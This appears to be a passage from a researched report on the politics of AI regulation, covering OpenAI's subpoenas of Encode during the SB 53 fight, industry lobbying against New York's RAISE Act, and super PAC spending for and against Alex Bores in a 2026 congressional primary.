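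Hendrycks's role as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI was public, and so was Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI. A year later, OpenAI suspected another sponsoring group of having an undisclosed connection to Musk.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. It issued both subpoenas in its lawsuit with Musk over its original nonprofit mission and its governance. Encode had filed an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) in that case, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

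The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoena in September, but Calvin gave few details until Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not wanted the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI instead of a debate about the bill. On 10 October he published a long thread accusing the company of using its quarrel with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. He said the subpoena demanded all his private communications about SB 53, and he connected it with OpenAI's letter asking Newsom to loosen the bill's requirements. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had also posted that the company had "worked to improve" the bill, which did not match Calvin's experience of the negotiations.

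Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, countered that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit, and that Encode had invited questions by supporting Musk without having "fully disclosed" its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon published an excerpt that he said contained all the document requests.

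Encode formally replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would therefore hand over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI had not responded by 10 October. Goldman cites San Francisco Standard reporting that the company had offered little evidence for its suspicion. The subpoenas had neither obtained documents from Encode nor stopped SB 53.

Kwon's question about money was fair. A group that intervenes in a lawsuit between two rich adversaries can expect people to ask who funds it. Encode's denial was specific, but a published list of donors would have been more convincing. The demand for communications about a bill is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have asked for records of payments from Musk and his companies instead. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog that received a similar subpoena, said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered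 "man I wish". He said it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

SB 53 would also be an odd way for Musk to attack OpenAI. Its main duties apply to every frontier developer above the revenue threshold, so xAI would have to meet them too once it was large enough. A company might accept that burden to hurt a competitor, but OpenAI would then need to explain why Musk chose a bill that mostly requires companies to publish documents.

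Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the subpoena. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed that Musk was out to harm OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him over things he had done in public. Encode had three full-time employees, and one of Encode's vice-presidents described OpenAI as a half-trillion-dollar company. Answering a broad subpoena takes up a small group's time even if the group hands over nothing, and this one arrived during the last weeks of negotiation over the bill.

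### The opponents' interests

Opponents of the bills also had financial interests, most of them obvious. OpenAI and Meta would have had to comply with SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. None of the three hid this, and an interest in avoiding regulation does not make a legal objection wrong.

Fei-Fei Li's financial interest was less obvious to readers who knew her as an academic. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in World Labs, an AI company she co-founded. Supporters of SB 1047, which she opposed, could reasonably ask whether this affected her judgement, as critics had asked about Hendrycks and Gray Swan. The investment is weak evidence that it did. Li's worries about open models and university research fit the rest of her career, and she later helped lead the working group whose report Wiener used to expand SB 53, which would have been an unhelpful thing to do if she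 had been serving her investor. Anyone who thinks Gray Swan discredits Hendrycks's arguments would also have to think World Labs discredits Li's.

In New York, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, fought the RAISE Act. The network's name does not disclose that backing. State records that Transformer examined in October 2025 show that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. One contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and mobilising the public through petitions and social media. Weiss-Blatt complains that the AI-safety movement looks like a popular movement but is organised from the top. The same complaint could be made about the network, since it has a venture capital backer and the records directly show that it contracted for the recruitment of supporters.

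The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act cost nearly $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Its Facebook advertisements cost between $57,000 and $70,000 and appeared about two million times, and some linked to a form letter to the governor. The network did not answer Transformer's questions. Gounardes said he had not seen lobbying so intense since social media companies tried to stop his bill to protect children online.

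The total was modest. Transformer estimated that the network spent at least $300,000 on AI bills in New York, about an eighth of the Action Fund's total spending in 2024. Comparing one state campaign with a whole organisation's budget is rough, but it shows that the AI-safety groups were not always the poorer side. Spending rose sharply when the fight moved from bills to elections.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

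Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group says it supports regulating AI but wants Congress to take the lead. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

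Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the state bills, explained the super PAC's strategy in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said it was meant to help friends and hurt opponents, but also to signal to other politicians that they could expect to become targets if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores had likewise complained that the spending would scare off other legislators. Kovacevich also thought the super PAC was a response to Anthropic's growing involvement in state legislation.

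Leading the Future worked against Bores through a subsidiary committee called Think Big. In January 2026, Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one of its advertisements made false statements about his work for Palantir. The committee continued its campaign. By then it had recorded spending $326,000 on a new advertisement, after nearly $120,000 on an earlier one, according to City & State (2026). The focus on Palantir was awkward because one of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. That focus also suggests that the group did not expect Manhattan Democrats to vote against Bores for regulating AI.

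Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bellan, 2026, *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*). Public First Action's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the New York congressional race in February with $450,000 for Bores. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

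### What the federal filings show

Three days after the primary, Fortune reported that $19 million had been spent for Bores and $8 million against him. Federal filings support both figures fairly well. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which adds up the filings, puts Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for Bores at $15.03 million. *Think Big* (2026), Transformer's page on the opposing committee, puts spending against him at $8.16 million.

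Until the last two weeks, however, the committee attacking Bores had spent more than Jobs and Democracy PAC. This is based on an early-June version of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and the committees' 10 June reports to the Federal Election Commission, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) and Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

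| Running total | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | Think Big, against Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | $3.0 million | $4.2 million | Transformer |
| 10 June | $3.9 million | $6.5 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big |
| Final, as of 1 December | $15.0 million | $8.2 million | Transformer |

Jobs and Democracy PAC therefore reported about $11 million, nearly three-quarters of its total, between 10 June and the vote on 23 June. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists the individual payments, which paid for advertising on television, in newspapers, on digital billboards and on a billboard truck. Many entries are for identical amounts, including six digital purchases of $294,142 in three days and five of $114,285 on one day. These could be separate instalments or the same purchase reported twice. If every same-day repeat from 15 to 17 June were a duplicate,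 the committee's total would fall by about $2.1 million to roughly $13 million, still far more than Think Big spent.

Other committees account for most of the difference between $15 million and Fortune's $19 million. By early June, You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million for Bores, and Dream NYC had spent nearly $600,000. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 later that month. A few more purchases by You Can Push Back bring the documented total to almost $18 million.

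It is harder to say how much of this money came from Anthropic. About 94% of what Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action and a related committee, Public First, so few of the original donors appear on the PAC's donor list. The Associated Press described the groups supporting Bores as only partly funded by Anthropic (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Anthropic employees gave as well. Daniel Ziegler contributed $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 that Dream NYC had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

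By early June, Bores's own campaign had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's president, Brockman, was meanwhile helping to fund Leading the Future, which was trying to defeat Bores. Anthropic gave to Public First Action as a company, whereas the backers that reporters list for Leading the Future include Brockman and investors in OpenAI but not OpenAI itself.

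The charge of hidden influence applies more to the timing of the money than to its source, since reporters had known of Anthropic's $20 million since February. Jobs and Democracy PAC's last regular report before the primary covered contributions only up to 3 June, as its later letter to the commission, *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), confirms. The PAC reported most of its spending after that date. Voters could follow the spending almost daily, but they could not look up who had given the PAC any money that arrived in the final three weeks. A group that asks AI companies to be more open should have been willing to publish that information early.

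### The results

Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had his own large donor in former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom he once worked and who contributed $10 million in support. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would take his cues from neither of the two AI companies that had taken "such an unusual interest" in the race.

Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Bores, did not get a friendlier candidate when Lasher beat him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's account may be partly true, but it leaves out the much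 larger sum that other groups spent on Bores's behalf. Lasher was the favourite anyway, according to Rogelberg. Kovacevich said that Public First Action had fallen short of its aim of showing that it could elect a champion of AI regulation, but he thought it too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

Across all the races of 2026 up to late June, groups that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favoured lighter regulation $22 million. By then it was out of date, if it had ever been accurate, to describe the supporters of regulation as a few underfunded activists facing the whole technology industry. It was also out of date to say that a handful of philanthropists paid for everything, because an AI company had become one of the largest donors on the side of regulation.

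This election money came too late to affect the wording of the bills that critics had objected to. SB 1047 had failed and the RAISE Act had passed the legislature before Leading the Future existed, and Newsom signed SB 53 months before Jobs and Democracy PAC spent anything on Bores. The money could well affect later bills, because an ambitious legislator now knows that a frontier AI bill may attract millions of dollars in attacks, and that one Anthropic likes may attract millions in support. The prospect of support creates as much of a conflict of interest as the prospect of attacks.

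Scott Wiener, who introduced the two Californian bills, did better than Bores. In November 2026, San Francisco elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. His opponent, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, conceded (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Pelosi leaves the seat in January, and Wiener may soon have to vote on a national law that would override SB 53.
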